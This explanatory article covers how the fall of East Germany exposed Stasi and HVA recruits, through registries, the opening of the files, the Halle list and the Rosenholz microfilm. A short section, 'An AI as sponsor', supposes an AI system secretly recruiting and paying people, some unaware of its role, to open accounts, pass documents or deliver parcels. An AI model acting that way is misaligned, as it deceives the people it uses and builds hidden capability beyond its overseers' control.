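# How the fall of a sponsor exposes its secret networks: the Stasi files, the Rosenholz index, post-Soviet archives and the records of an AI

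## How can a sponsor's fall expose everyone it recruited?

A secret service gets much of its information from people who do not officially belong to it. It recruits them, directs them through an officer called a handler and hides the connection from everyone around them, often for decades. The sponsor is the state or organisation the service acts for. An agent works secretly for a foreign intelligence service, while an informer reports on fellow citizens to their own country's security service. Both are recruits, as are people who help a sponsor without knowing whom they serve.

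While the sponsor is in power, its secret network is hard for outsiders to uncover, because the intelligence service running it keeps recruits from knowing much about one another. But the service has to know who they all are, and it records their identities. If the regime falls and someone else gets those records, people who stayed hidden for thirty years may lose their cover within months.

The best-documented case is East Germany. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi (MfS in German), was both secret police and intelligence service from 1950 to 1990. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and about 173,000 informers inside the country, whom it called unofficial collaborators (*inoffizielle Mitarbeiter*, or IM). Its foreign branch, the HVA, ran agents in West Germany and other Western countries. Markus Wolf headed the HVA from 1952 to 1986. Its most famous agent, Günter Guillaume,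 was an aide to the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, who resigned over the affair in 1974. The KGB was the Stasi's Soviet counterpart and senior partner, with liaison officers in all the Stasi's main directorates. The KGB ended with the Soviet Union in 1991.

### How a network limits the damage of an arrest

Secret networks protect themselves through compartmentalisation, which means that each person learns only what their own task requires. In a cell system, members of a small group know one another and perhaps one officer above them, but no one in other cells. A sensitive source may work outside any cell and deal with only one handler. If police arrest a recruit, he cannot give away people he has never heard of, however long they question him.

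Cover names further limit the little that a recruit knows. The Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi's archive, describes the recruitment of Werner Stiller, an East German physicist, on a page about his later flight, *Tatortuntersuchungsprotokoll zum Diebstahl von geheimen Unterlagen durch Werner Stiller*. A talent-spotter with the cover name "Leo Haustein", who looked for promising students for the HVA, approached him near the end of his degree in Leipzig. In 1970 the Stasi enlisted him as "Stahlmann" and passed him on to a handler with the cover name "Werner". If anyone had interrogated Stiller that year, he could probably have described both men but given only their cover names.

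*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) treats this kind of secrecy as a trade-off. A criminal organisation that spreads information widely among its members may work better, partly because they trust one another more, but it also becomes more vulnerable to the police. The paper shows how this trade-off can make both hierarchies and cells sensible ways to organise.

A state's secret service can run a more secretive network than a gang can. Gang members have to trust one another because no court enforces their bargains. A state service's recruits don't need to trust one another, or even meet, because the service pays them, instructs them and tries to get them out if things go wrong. But everything that members would otherwise pass to one another goes through headquarters.

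### Why the sponsor writes the names down all the same

If a cell's only contact dies or goes to prison, its members lose touch with the sponsor until headquarters finds another way to reach them, which requires knowing who they are. Headquarters also needs this information when handlers retire, fall ill or move to other desks, since a good source may go on for twenty years. The successor needs the source's name, address and agreed signals, and some idea of what the source has delivered before. A finance department will also want some record of who is being paid, because an officer who hands out cash to people nobody else has met could easily invent them.

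Reports need rating too, preferably by someone other than the handler, who has an interest in his own source looking good. In the HVA's science and technology sector, Department V evaluated the results of the espionage and put them to use. Glocke (2002), in *Werner Stiller*, puts its staff at about 100, more than any of the three departments that collected the information. An HVA order in the Stasi-Mediathek directed offers of scientific and technical information to Department V, which had to supply a written opinion on request, or a list of what it wanted. Such evaluators can work without meeting the source, but to judge whether the same person was right last time they need a stable label, so a number or code name has to appear on all the paperwork.

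The Stasi's own definition of registration addresses a different concern, that two officers might unknowingly work on the same person. One might be trying to recruit as a source someone the other was preparing to arrest. The MfS's *Wörterbuch der politisch-operativen Arbeit* (1985), the ministry's secret dictionary of working terms, gives the purposes of central registration: to make one unit clearly responsible for a person, to gather the information about that person there, and to coordinate all measures with that unit.

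According to the Stasi-Mediathek, Department XII, the central registry, allowed a person to be active in only one registered case at a time. An officer interested in someone could ask the registry to check the name. This rule works only if the registry covers everyone, because a second officer might mistakenly approach any informer missing from it. Even the HVA, which had its own registry, linked its cards to the central one. The registry is so dangerous in a collapse because it had to be complete to be useful.

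The registry kept an index, a set of cards or database entries that linked real names, code names and case numbers and pointed to the files. The Stasi gave each case a registration number that appeared on all its cards. The case file held what the recruit had signed and reported, and what they were paid. The Stasi's central card index of persons has entries on about six million people, most of whom it had only checked or watched, so a card alone does not show that someone was an informer.

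The cards are also much less bulky than the folders. According to the Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives*, the surviving papers fill 111 kilometres of shelf, of which the cards, from some 5,700 separate indexes, take up about 12. A single index on microfilm is much easier to carry off in the last days of a regime than kilometres of folders.

### One hundred recruits

The differences are easier to see in an invented network of 100 recruits and ten handlers, each of whom runs ten recruits. Every recruit knows his handler by a false name, and one in five also knows one other recruit, such as a courier. Each handler knows his own ten recruits and can identify two more from office talk. Headquarters keeps one index of all 100 recruits.

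| What the other side gets | Recruits it can identify | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| One captured recruit | 1, sometimes 2 | The handler's real name and at least 98 recruits |
| One defecting handler | 12 | 88 recruits of the other handlers |
| One captured index | 100 | Evidence of what each of them did |

Suppose that the police catch two of the hundred recruits in an average year. Each arrest exposes 1.2 people on average, so the network loses 2.4 recruits a year and can replace them. If all the recruits knew each other, the first arrest could expose them all. Suppose also that there is a one-in-forty chance each year that the regime collapses and the index falls into other hands. The expected loss from a collapse is 100 × 1/40, or 2.5 recruits a year, which is almost the same as the loss from arrests. But the network loses nobody this way for decades and then loses everyone at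 once, and keeping the recruits apart does not reduce that loss.

Stiller's later career is a real case of the middle row. He joined the HVA's staff in 1972, became a handler, and crossed to West Berlin on 18 January 1979. Glocke credits his information with 17 arrests and reports more than a hundred investigations by the federal prosecutor. The Stasi pulled at least 15 further recruits out of West Germany for fear that he would expose them. These numbers probably go well beyond his own recruits, although he was only a first lieutenant. As party secretary of his department, he had a wider view of its affairs. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, he also took documents from the safe of his department head's secretary on the evening of his flight. The material he delivered came to 20,000 pages on microfilm. The invented figure of 12 is therefore on the low side for a handler who can also take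 documents from a safe.

The people whom the Stasi withdrew may well have stayed free because the Stasi still existed. It could work out whom Stiller might name, warn them and give them somewhere to go. It also questioned the recruits who had worked with him as part of a large inquiry into what had gone wrong. It could hardly have done so if he alone had known who they were. The central records protected recruits against the loss of a handler, but when the sponsor itself collapses, the index is at its most exposed and nobody is left to organise a withdrawal.

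The bottom row of the table also has a weakness. HVA officers began destroying their files in November 1989. In the former headquarters, the BStU, the federal agency that administered the Stasi's papers until 2021, found hardly any documents about the networks, although indexes and databases survived. An investigator may therefore have a hundred names but evidence against very few of them. Some of the names may not even belong to recruits. The registry entered one person in an ordinary Stasi informer's case, but according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the HVA could also enter an agent's relatives and contacts under the same case.

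### How a collapse moves the records

An archive can change hands in several ways, sometimes in more than one. Citizens may occupy the offices before the staff can destroy everything, as East Germans did from December 1989. A successor state may inherit the records along with the buildings. Officers who have lost their salaries may sell what they can carry, or an insider may copy records and leak them out of conscience or spite. A foreign power may seize an archive or acquire it through its intelligence service. After 1989 the CIA obtained a microfilmed HVA index, later called Rosenholz, and accounts still differ on how.

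Who learns the names, and when, depends a lot on the route. After an occupation, the public at least presses for the files to be opened, and the recruits, the people they reported on and the newspapers may all find out at about the same time. A foreign service with an index has good reason to keep quiet, because it can watch the people listed, arrest them one by one, or press them to change sides. A recruit may live for years without knowing that the service has his name.

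A new government that inherits the records and rejects the old regime may use them to remove the regime's informers from public office. But one that wants to keep the network running will lock the records away, and then the regime's fall exposes nobody. Records that are sold may be unreliable, since the seller can leave out his friends and has a motive to add names that fetch a good price. Leaked records can have the same problem, because the person who copied them also chose them. If an archive is occupied, outsiders can at least check where a card was filed and whether other records match it.

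### An AI as sponsor

An AI system could be a sponsor in the same sense as the Stasi. In a hypothetical case, it might persuade or pay people to open accounts, pass on documents or deliver a parcel, some of them perhaps believing that they were working for an ordinary company. The system might also be the handler of every recruit. Its logs, the stored record of what it received, wrote and did, could then serve as both index and case file, even if nobody had set out to compile a list of names. The company that developed the system might open those logs in its own investigation, or a court might order it to. The question is whether a shutdown or a seizure would then expose the AI's recruits all at once, as the end of East Germany exposed so many of the Stasi's.

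## How were the Stasi's files saved and opened?

Stasi officers began destroying files in early November 1989, as the East German government was losing control of the streets. Their shredders could not handle the volume, so they also burned and pulped paper, and tore up a great deal by hand, putting the pieces in sacks to dispose of later. In mid-November a new government under Hans Modrow renamed the Stasi the Office for National Security, but most of the staff kept their jobs and keys, and the destruction continued.

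On 4 December residents of Erfurt saw smoke over the Stasi's district office, suspected that the officers were burning files, and went in. Groups in Leipzig, Rostock, Suhl and other towns did the same that evening or in the next few days. The occupiers brought in public prosecutors to seal rooms and cabinets, and set up citizens' committees to guard the buildings and watch the staff. Few committee members had ever seen a Stasi file, so they often had to take an officer's word for what a room contained.

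The Stasi kept control of its Berlin headquarters for another six weeks. On 15 January 1990 New Forum, the best-known opposition group, called a demonstration outside the gates, and the crowd got in. A citizens' committee then took charge there too. The delay gave the HVA, whose offices were in the same complex, more time to destroy its files.

Much of the domestic archive survived partly because of how the Stasi had stored it. The Bundesarchiv (2025), Germany's Federal Archives, which took over the files in 2021, divides them into two groups: the working departments' papers, many of which were still in officers' rooms when the ministry was being dissolved, and cases that the central registry had already put into storage. An officer could tear up the folder in his own cabinet, but the registry's cards would still show that there had been a case. The Stasi had also microfilmed large quantities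 of paper, generally as a backup in case of disaster, so the information could survive even if the original was destroyed.

### The torn pages

The new archive took over about 16,000 containers of torn paper in 1990, most of them sacks. The German federal government's *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026), a report to parliament, describes the progress made in restoring them. By January 2026, archivists had restored about 1.74 million sheets by hand, wholly or in part, from some 600 containers. Computers had added about 91,000 pages from another 23. Less than 4 per cent of the containers had therefore been processed. If the rest are about as full as the 600, they hold around 45 million more sheets.

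Computers were supposed to speed this up. A pilot project began in 2007, and its software could make torn pages legible again. But the scanners were not good enough for work on such a scale, and people would have had to redo too much by hand. The project stopped in 2016, and the government's procurement office ended the contract in January 2023 at the archive's request. Later that year the archive asked companies and universities for new proposals, but none had a product already doing a comparable job. According to the German government, the cost cannot be predicted reliably and could run from tens to hundreds of millions of euros. The archive has proposed a three-million-euro trial to find out, but there is currently no money for it in the budget.

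For now, staff continue the work by hand. They have looked through more than half of the containers to decide which to restore first. The missing 45 million sheets would add only about 5 per cent to the archive's roughly 887 million intact sheets, but they may matter more than their number suggests because officers had some choice in what they tore up.

### Open or closed?

Once the files were secure, East Germans began to argue about what to do with them. From spring 1990 the press kept reporting new Stasi crimes and exposing people in responsible positions as informers. In August the People's Chamber, the East German parliament freely elected in March, passed a law that banned destroying the files and gave everyone the Stasi had watched access to them. According to *The files are ours*, an online history of the 1989 revolution, the West German government wanted to keep the files closed,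 and the treaty that united the two states did not include the law.

Those who wanted the files closed feared revenge. They also doubted that a democracy should use what a secret police had collected by bugging homes and opening letters. But people who had been spied on wanted to know who had done it, and worried that informers would stay in public office with nobody able to check their pasts. In September 1990 civil rights activists occupied rooms in the former headquarters again, and some went on hunger strike. The two governments then added an agreement on the files to the treaty. Joachim Gauck, a pastor from Rostock who had sat in the People's Chamber, took charge of the files when Germany united in October.

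The Stasi Records Act of December 1991 largely followed the People's Chamber's law. It also partly met the objections by banning use of the files in general, with a list of exceptions. Ordinary archive law would keep such papers closed for decades. The German federal government justifies opening them while the people concerned are still alive by citing the strong public interest in coming to terms with the dictatorship.

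### Who may see what

BStU's *Stasi Records Act* (2017), an official English translation, gives the rules as they stood that year. Parliament has amended the Act since, most recently in December 2022, but the basic scheme remains. What people can see depends on their relation to the Stasi.

| Who asks | What they can get | What the archive holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Someone the Stasi spied on | Their own file, copies of it, and the real names of informers who reported on them | Personal data about other victims and bystanders |
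| A close relative of someone dead or missing | The relative's file, for purposes such as clearing their name | The same |
| A former informer | Their own personal record, and their reports if they show a legitimate reason | Personal data about the people they reported on |
| A public employer | Information on whether someone in a listed post worked for the Stasi | Anything not necessary for that purpose |
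| A researcher or journalist | Records on officers, adult informers and public figures in their public role | Most personal data about anyone else who has not consented |

The Act defines an informer as someone who agreed to supply the Stasi with information. Many people were both informers and targets, so the archive decides a person's status separately for each piece of information, according to why the Stasi recorded it. If a man reported on his colleagues in 1975 and the Stasi tapped his telephone in 1983, he can read the 1983 file as a victim, but the rules for informers apply when he asks for the 1975 file.

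Finding either file usually takes two steps. The Bundesarchiv starts with a card index, F 16, which lists people by their real names and in many cases gives a registration number. Staff then look up that number in a second index, F 22, which shows the type of case and where the file is. The Stasi deliberately kept the two indexes separate. An F 16 card with a registration number did not by itself show whether the person was an informer or under surveillance, and F 22 contained no real names.

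Suppose a woman applies to see her file and learns that the Stasi watched her through an informer with the cover name "Linden". She does not have to give a reason for applying, and reading the file is free. Before the archive gives her copies, it blacks out personal data about other people the Stasi spied on, such as a neighbour's illness or a friend's affair, but it leaves "Linden" visible. If the records allow staff to identify him beyond doubt, she can ask for his real name and that of the officer who handled him. His wish to stay anonymous does not prevent disclosure. The main exception is that the archive withholds the names of people who informed on her before they turned 18.

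"Linden" has much weaker rights. He can see his own personal record, but he must show a legitimate reason to read the reports he wrote, and even then the interests of the people in them may outweigh his. Otherwise a former informer could use the archive to look up what he once found out about his neighbours. No one may use against the woman what the Stasi collected by spying on her, except in narrow cases such as a serious criminal investigation.

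### Checks on people in public posts

A public employer that wants to check someone must send the archive a request. The archive considers whether the purpose is lawful and within the employer's duties, and how much information it requires. The person must know about the check. The employer usually receives a written answer, and it can see the records themselves only if that answer is not enough.

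According to the BStU's 2017 text, people open to such checks include members of governments and parliaments, judges, senior officials and army officers, and some sports officials. Employers can ask about anyone else in public service only if facts suggest that the person worked for the Stasi. The same text gives 31 December 2019 as the end date for most of these checks. Parliament later moved the date, and the Bundesarchiv's report for July 2023 to June 2025 still has chapters on checks of elected representatives, judges and leading officials.

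Some informers no longer show up in a check. Since an amendment of 1996, the archive leaves out people who agreed to inform but demonstrably supplied nothing. It also leaves out conscripts who passed on no personal information and stopped when their military service ended. For most posts, it reports nothing if the only signs of informing date from before 1976, unless the person committed a crime or violated basic principles of humanity. That time limit does not apply to ministers and elected representatives. If the archive discovers in the course of its work that one of them was an informer, it has to notify the responsible authority without waiting for a request.

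The Act regulates what an employer may learn. It does not require anyone's dismissal, and other laws govern what the employer does with the information.

### The suit over Angela Merkel's files

In 2026 a Berlin court had to apply the rule on public figures to the former chancellor Angela Merkel, who grew up in East Germany. Marcel Luthe, chairman of the Good Governance Union, had sued the Federal Archives for any Stasi records on her, to research her conduct in East Germany's last years. The court dismissed his suit on 12 March, according to *Court Upholds Secrecy of Any Merkel Stasi Records After Lawsuit Fails* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Thomas Brooke's *German Court Blocks Angela Merkel Files in Stasi Archives* cites the *Berliner Zeitung* for the outcome and for the legal costs of about €20,000 that Luthe has to pay.

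Particle.news' *Berlin Court Rejects Lawsuit Seeking Merkel Stasi Files* summarises the court's reasons, which stay close to the Act. Researchers have no open-ended right to records, and the archive must balance their aims against the privacy of living people. Merkel was not a public figure or office-holder while the Stasi was active, because she took on her first public roles in February and April 1990, when it was already being dissolved. Luthe also pointed to a post she had allegedly held in the FDJ, the state youth organisation, but the judges thought it too minor to justify access. He could still seek an appeal.

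None of this shows whether the archive has papers on Merkel. Nor is it evidence that she was an informer, because the same privacy rule covers anyone in the files who had no public role at the time. The suit followed online claims that she had a Stasi code name, but Particle.news notes that the coverage reports no evidence for them.

### How many people have asked

The Bundesarchiv's latest count puts the archive, including 47.8 million index cards, at about 112.5 kilometres, slightly more than older counts. Staff can search nearly 98 per cent of it by a person's name.

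The Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv received 7,353,885 applications and requests between 1991 and 2020, according to its own fact sheet. Only 3,332,048 of these came from citizens who wanted to see records or get copies, though the total is often quoted as the number of people who wanted to read their files. Even the citizens' figure can include several applications from the same person. The other four million or so include employers' checks, pension cases, compensation claims and research. *Die Stasi-Überlieferung im Bundesarchiv* (2024) gives a newer total of about 7.5 million.

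The yearly application figures in the press seem to cover citizens only. They fell from 56,526 in 2019 to 30,603 in 2021 and have changed little since, with 31,120 in 2025 and 16,186 in the first half of 2026. DPA International's *Thousands of Germans access Stasi files, 35 years after reunification* (2025) reports 16,213 applications "from citizens" for the first half of 2025, which fits this series. The German federal government gives a higher average of about 41,000 a year since 2021, probably because it also counts requests from authorities and researchers.

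The government also expects a marked rise in 2026, because parliament has improved compensation for victims of the dictatorship, and applicants often need the files to prove their case. If the two half-year figures are comparable, there is no sign of a rise among citizens yet, as the 2026 figure is 27 lower than the 2025 figure.

### The Halle list

Names also came out through an anonymous list that began to circulate in July 1992 in Halle, an industrial city in the south of the former East Germany. It named 4,500 people who had allegedly informed for the Stasi there. For decades the public did not know who had compiled it. The people who compiled it now speak on camera for the first time in a documentary by the public broadcaster MDR. The film is available online and will be broadcast on television on 10 November 2026.

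According to an account retold in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger (2026), Ulrich Schlademann, a Protestant pastor whose duties in 1990 included reading Stasi files, came across rucksacks full of microfilm about the Stasi's informers in Halle by chance. The film listed the informers' cover names, real names and addresses together, so anyone who had it could identify them without going from one index to the other, a step the Stasi had built in as a safeguard.

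Schlademann shared the find with six friends, and they jokingly called themselves the seven samurai. Most of them had belonged to environmental groups that the Stasi spied on. Thirty informers contributed to the 800-page Stasi file on one of them, Matthias Waschitschka. The friends spent whole nights typing names from the film onto floppy disks, and they later kept one disk under a beer mug in their local pub. Waschitschka found his girlfriend's name. The group also found the name of Günther Henry Schramm, a friend and a founder of the local environmental movement, who had joined the Greens and run for the federal parliament. Schlademann confronted him and told him to confess to his group.

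The seven say that at first they only wanted to keep the data safe. People in Berlin were reportedly burning files, and Schlademann had heard that some in the federal government wanted to lock the rest away for good. Their work after unification changed their minds. Four of them sat on commissions that examined the pasts of professors, other university staff and administrators, where they watched people sign statements denying any involvement with the Stasi, although the group knew those people's names were on the film.

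They argued for several nights and then voted, and not everyone was in favour. They posted 32 envelopes at night, from different letterboxes, to parties, organisations and newsrooms. On 11 July 1992 the Halle edition of *Bild*, Germany's biggest tabloid, reported the story, and it later printed the whole list. Werner Meier, then its deputy editor, says the edition's circulation rose from 40,000 to 250,000. The paper had asked readers beforehand how they would react, and Meier says it would have held back if they had all wanted to hang the people named.

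Schramm resigned. He admits that his reports were underhand, but insists that he put nobody in prison and made nothing up. Some people in Halle called the publication a witch hunt, while others were glad to learn who had betrayed them. Prosecutors opened a case against persons unknown but never identified them.

The seven knew that they were breaking the law, and one of them, Henning Schaarschmidt, says that this was part of the attraction. Which law they broke is less clear. Under BStU's text of the Act, private holders of Stasi records must report them to the authorities. People who had obtained records unlawfully could escape punishment if they came forward within three months of the Act taking effect, but that period had ended by July 1992. The seven therefore probably broke the Act by not reporting the microfilm. The Act also makes it a crime to publish personal data about people the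 Stasi spied on, or about bystanders, but this provision does not cover informers. Whether printing a name was a crime may have depended on whether that person had been an informer, which the seven could not have established from a list of 4,500 people.

The objection that nobody got a hearing is also strongest here. Someone facing an official check at least knew about it, and anyone who disputed what the archive held could have a note of the dispute added to the records. The people on the list first saw their names in public, with no indication of what, if anything, they had reported. Four years later parliament stopped the archive from telling employers about recruits who had supplied nothing, but the newspaper had already named any such recruits in Halle.

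The group's reasons were good ones for rescuing the microfilm in 1990, when nobody could be sure that the files would survive or stay open, but weaker ones for publishing it in July 1992. By then the Stasi Records Act had been in force for half a year, victims could ask who had informed on them, and public employers could request checks. If officials were lying to the commissions, the group could have pressed for checks on those officials without giving *Bild* the names of thousands of people who held no public post, although it might have had to wait for the answers.

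Others in the film disagree. The historian Anita Krätzner-Ebert considers the list invaluable for the public debate about individual guilt. Waschitschka says he would do it again. Rudenz Schramm, whose name was on the list, says it was right that he had to face what he had done.

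## What was the Rosenholz index, and how does it identify an agent?

Rosenholz (German for "rosewood") is the name for the CIA's microfilm of the HVA's card indexes and for the copies made from it. HVA officers shredded the original cards in 1990, so the microfilm and its copies are now the best guide to East Germany's agents in the West. Helmut Müller-Enbergs, a researcher at the Stasi records agency, described them in *Die Entschlüsselung der Akte „Rosenholz“* (2005), published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. He writes that a German counter-intelligence officer chose the name from three suggestions, all beginning with R.

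### How the HVA took itself apart

The rest of the Stasi had to stop destroying papers once the citizens' committees took control, but the HVA was given permission to continue. Lorries took about a hundred loads of its shredded paper away from the Berlin headquarters, according to *The “Rosenholz-Archives” Myth and Reality* (2012) by Müller-Enbergs and Thomas Wegener Friis.

The cards were harder to destroy than the files, because the central registry kept them mixed in with other departments' cards. In December 1989 the HVA still expected to survive in some form. On 14 December the Modrow government decided to replace the Stasi with two services, one for foreign intelligence and one for domestic counter-intelligence, so the HVA's cards had to be removed from the common index. A team of HVA officers took their own cards, in alphabetical order, to the registry and searched the central index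 by hand for the matching ones. They removed the cards of people who interested only the HVA. If another department was also interested in someone, they wrote a new card that didn't mention the HVA. The old cards went into a shredder in the next room.

The crowd that entered the headquarters on 15 January 1990 interrupted this work only briefly. The Round Table, where the government and the opposition negotiated the transition, soon authorised the officers to resume. According to the BStU, small groups of officers gathered the remaining papers in a few rooms and shredded them day and night, starting with the most sensitive. By the free elections in March, nobody was still discussing a new foreign service, and the reorganisation had become a liquidation. The officers were still sorting cards on 9 April. In June the HVA reported to its political supervisors that it had destroyed almost everything.

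About 13,000 of the HVA's 63,000 cases survived in some form, though these were generally the least important. The officers removing cards from the central index also missed some, because clerks had often spelled names by ear. For certain people, the handwritten replacement cards are now the archive's only link to the HVA, presumably because a new card in an old index suggests that someone removed the original.

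The citizens' committee in Leipzig refused to hand over the files of the HVA's regional branch to the state authorities, and the files survived. Researchers have learned a good deal from them about the HVA's daily work, according to *Der Deutsche Bundestag 1949 bis 1989 in den Akten* (2013), a study the records agency wrote for the German parliament.

### A backup for wartime

The microfilm existed because the Stasi had prepared for war. It first filmed its person cards in 1973, for everyday use, and later made safety films on 16-millimetre rolls, which it kept in steel containers that staff could quickly take away if war threatened. At the end of 1988 the HVA had 160 such containers ready. The whole index of persons, about 350,000 cards including those on foreigners, fitted on 63 rolls, which Müller-Enbergs compares to tins of skin cream. One person could have carried a copy of the entire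 index out of the building during the winter that a team of officers spent picking cards out of drawers.

No one remembered the films until March 1990. The government's special commissioner, Werner Fischer, ordered their immediate destruction on 28 March, with the agreement of the civil rights movement. Staff cut the films up between 6 and 8 April and burned the pieces near Berlin on 11 April. The record of the operation lists the Stasi's own films in detail but describes the HVA's only vaguely, as "previously destroyed film materials". Müller-Enbergs and Friis ask whether someone wanted the public to think that the HVA's films no longer existed. A less sinister possibility is that whoever wrote the record took the HVA's word that they had been destroyed.

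The last firm trace of the film is from 28 December 1989, when the central registry handed a safety film to the head of an HVA department and drew up a detailed list of its contents. The next thing historians know for certain is that the CIA had a copy.

### KGB officer or HVA insider?

In one account, the CIA bought the films from the KGB. Rainer Hemman, a lieutenant colonel in the HVA, recalled that his superior ordered him in December 1989 to store the materials of Sub-Department 7, which looked after the microfilms, at the KGB's Berlin headquarters in Karlshorst. He put metal boxes in a black pilot's case and gave it to a KGB officer called Sascha Prinzipalov. In Moscow in 1992, Prinzipalov and a KGB colonel, Alexander Siubenko, supposedly passed the films to James Atwood, a CIA officer who had posed as a military historian in Berlin. All three men have died, and no firm evidence connects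 them with one another.

Reports of the price vary as much as reports of the place. Early estimates put it at about a million dollars. In 2003 people with links to the CIA said the agency had bought the files in Warsaw for 65,000 dollars. Some in German counter-intelligence think the whole KGB story is disinformation meant to hide the real seller.

Müller-Enbergs and Friis argue that Hemman's case cannot have contained the Rosenholz film, since the HVA did not receive it until 28 December. This is probably too strict, because Hemman gave no day and could have gone to Karlshorst in the last three days of the month. The HVA may also have had another safety film, because *Der Spiegel* found that its steel containers were still in the cellar of the headquarters in November. The date rules out an earlier delivery only if the film the registry handed over is the one that later reached the CIA,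 which nobody has proved.

The other account is that someone in the HVA sold the films. Markus Wolf, its former head, leaned towards this view, and Klaus Eichner, another former HVA officer, pointed to the poor security while the service was dissolving itself. The writer Peter-Ferdinand Koch claimed in 2011 that each of the HVA's last three leaders had a copy, and he came close to suggesting that they traded the index for immunity for their officers and agents. If there was such a deal, it did little to protect the agents, because German investigators used notes from the films to uncover most of the network. An inside sale fits the last document slightly better, because that document places the film with an HVA department head, but nobody has identified a seller.

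The date of the purchase is uncertain too. President George H. W. Bush heard about it before he left office on 20 January 1993, so the CIA must have had the films by then. Müller-Enbergs and Friis favour late 1992 or early 1993. They argue that German police had long known the code name "Topas" but needed the films to identify him as the NATO official Rainer Rupp, whom they arrested in July 1993. That shows when the Germans got the information, but the CIA could have had it for a year or two before sharing it.

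### How the copy came back

From 1993 the CIA let officers of the BfV, Germany's domestic counter-intelligence service, read the material in the United States. They could not take copies home, so they wrote out 1,929 cards by hand. In August 1993 Joachim Gauck, the head of the records agency, asked for the files themselves. The German authorities repeatedly refused, saying that releasing the files would endanger national security and that they were not Stasi documents. Gauck received the BfV's notes after it finished analysing them in 1995, but they stayed classified.

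Gerhard Schröder's government, which took office in 1998, was more willing to press the Americans, partly because the Greens in his coalition were close to the former East German civil rights movement. The breakthrough came in October 1999, and Germany received 381 CD-ROMs between 2000 and 2003. Researchers and journalists could use them once the government had declassified them.

The discs held pictures of cards on Germans only. The CIA kept the rest, although it gave some allied services the information on their own citizens. In February 2000 Ernst Uhrlau, who coordinated the intelligence services in the chancellor's office, asked the Nordic ambassadors in Berlin whether their governments would object if Germany received the cards on their citizens as well. Germany also approached Switzerland, Britain and France. Norway and Sweden agreed, and Finland was willing if it got full access to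 the Finnish material and only serious researchers could use it, but the plan was not carried out.

The Nordic countries then handled their shares differently. Denmark opened its share to researchers, who identified about twenty agents. Sweden had received at least 500 names, but the researcher Birgitta Almgren saw them only in 2010, with the help of the country's high court. She found that the CIA had apparently sent Sweden only person cards, with material on only about ten presumed agents. Finland's security police misread the information on one case and publicly accused the wrong man, a diplomat. In 2009 a Finnish court decided that the files should stay secret.

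### From a name to an agent

Rosenholz has the same two card indexes as the Stasi's central registry, F 16 for persons and F 22 for cases, plus a set of statistical sheets. An investigator links them by registration number. The records agency gives the example of Dirk Schneider, a West Berlin politician who sat in the West German parliament for the Greens from 1983 to 1985.

Schneider's F 16 card dates from 1975. Such a card gives a person's name, address, date of birth, occupation and employer, as well as the Stasi unit and officer in charge. The registration number is in the top right corner, and Schneider's was XV/4646/75. As in the central registry, the F 16 card gives no reason for the entry, so judging by the card alone, he could have been an agent, a target or an agent's neighbour. In 1983 the HVA added a second card with the same number for someone in his personal circle.

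The F 22 card for XV/4646/75 shows the type of case. The HVA used several types:

- An *IM file A* was for people such as sources and recruiters, and had separate volumes for the reports they delivered.
- An *IM file B* was for helpers who did not normally report but provided a flat for meetings or an address for letters.
- An *object case* collected material on an institution, such as a political party, and on the people in it.
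- A *security case* held data on people who interested the HVA for various other reasons.
- An *operational personal check* often served to find out whether the HVA could recruit someone.

Schneider's number belongs to an IM file A. His handlers had sent four volumes of reports to the archive by 1985, so someone in this case was supplying information. But there are two person cards, so it is still unclear who that was. The file type also leaves some doubt, because until 1988 the HVA opened such files on contacts who did not know they were talking to an intelligence service, and on people it hoped to recruit but might never approach.

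One way to choose between the two cards is by date, because the person with the earliest card was usually the main person in the case. Schneider's card is eight years older than the other. Some cards also have the letters "HP", for *Hauptperson* (main person), but this could mean someone the HVA was particularly interested in rather than the agent.

The statistical sheet is a better test. The HVA filled in one for each agent or contact, with the registration number and code name but no real name. The sheet gives the person's year of birth, home town, occupation and workplace, which an investigator can compare with the F 16 cards. It also records when, where and by whom the person was recruited, their motive, and any equipment they had received. The sheet for registration number XV/4646/75, from about 1988, gives the code name "Ludwig". The German copy of Rosenholz contains only 1,703 such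 sheets, nearly all on West Germans who were active in 1988, so they don't help to identify an agent who stopped working in 1970.

The last step uses SIRA, the HVA's own database of incoming intelligence, which was never part of Rosenholz and which researchers have been able to use since the end of 1998. One section duplicates the F 22 cards. Others list the items the HVA received, with each item's title, date of arrival, and the source's code name and registration number. Evaluators graded each item from I, "very valuable", to V, "without value". The section on politics and the military alone has about 167,000 items from 1969 to 1989.

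An entry from 1983, numbered SE8304698, gives the source as "H_Ludwig", with Schneider's registration number. Another entry shows that the HVA used only this item to write a report for East Germany's leader Erich Honecker, its envoy in Bonn and three senior HVA officers. The report, which has survived, describes how the Greens were preparing for a meeting with Honecker. An investigator can therefore get from the name of a member of parliament to the report written for Honecker without opening Schneider's file.

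The number of items SIRA lists for an agent also gives a rough idea of how active the agent was. The HVA might enter one long report as a single item or split it into several, so an agent with forty items did not necessarily deliver twice as much as one with twenty.

### One number, 29 cards

Schneider's case is unusually clear. The number XV/2873/62 belongs to "Anna", whose reports filled twelve volumes by the mid-1980s. Twenty-nine person cards carry that number. The oldest is for Johanna Olbrich, an East German who lived in West Germany under the name Sonja Lüneburg. From 1974 to 1985 she was secretary to Martin Bangemann, a leading liberal politician who became economics minister. Later cards are for people around her and for false identities the HVA used in her forged papers.

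Bangemann has one of the 29 cards. The minister's secretary was spying on him, but anyone who looked up his name, followed the number and found an IM file A with twelve volumes of reports might conclude that he was a prolific spy himself. His card dates from August 1984, although SIRA contains information that Olbrich gathered on him from 1975. The records agency cannot explain the delay. The HVA also did not always register agent and target together. For example, Chancellor Willy Brandt does not appear in the case of Günter Guillaume, the agent on his staff.

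A card can also belong to someone with no connection to espionage. Müller-Enbergs estimates that about 17,000 cards may be for false identities, and the HVA sometimes borrowed the details of real West Germans without their knowledge. It used those of Dieter Schanz, a Social Democratic member of parliament, for an East German agent, so he appears in the index under that agent's case.

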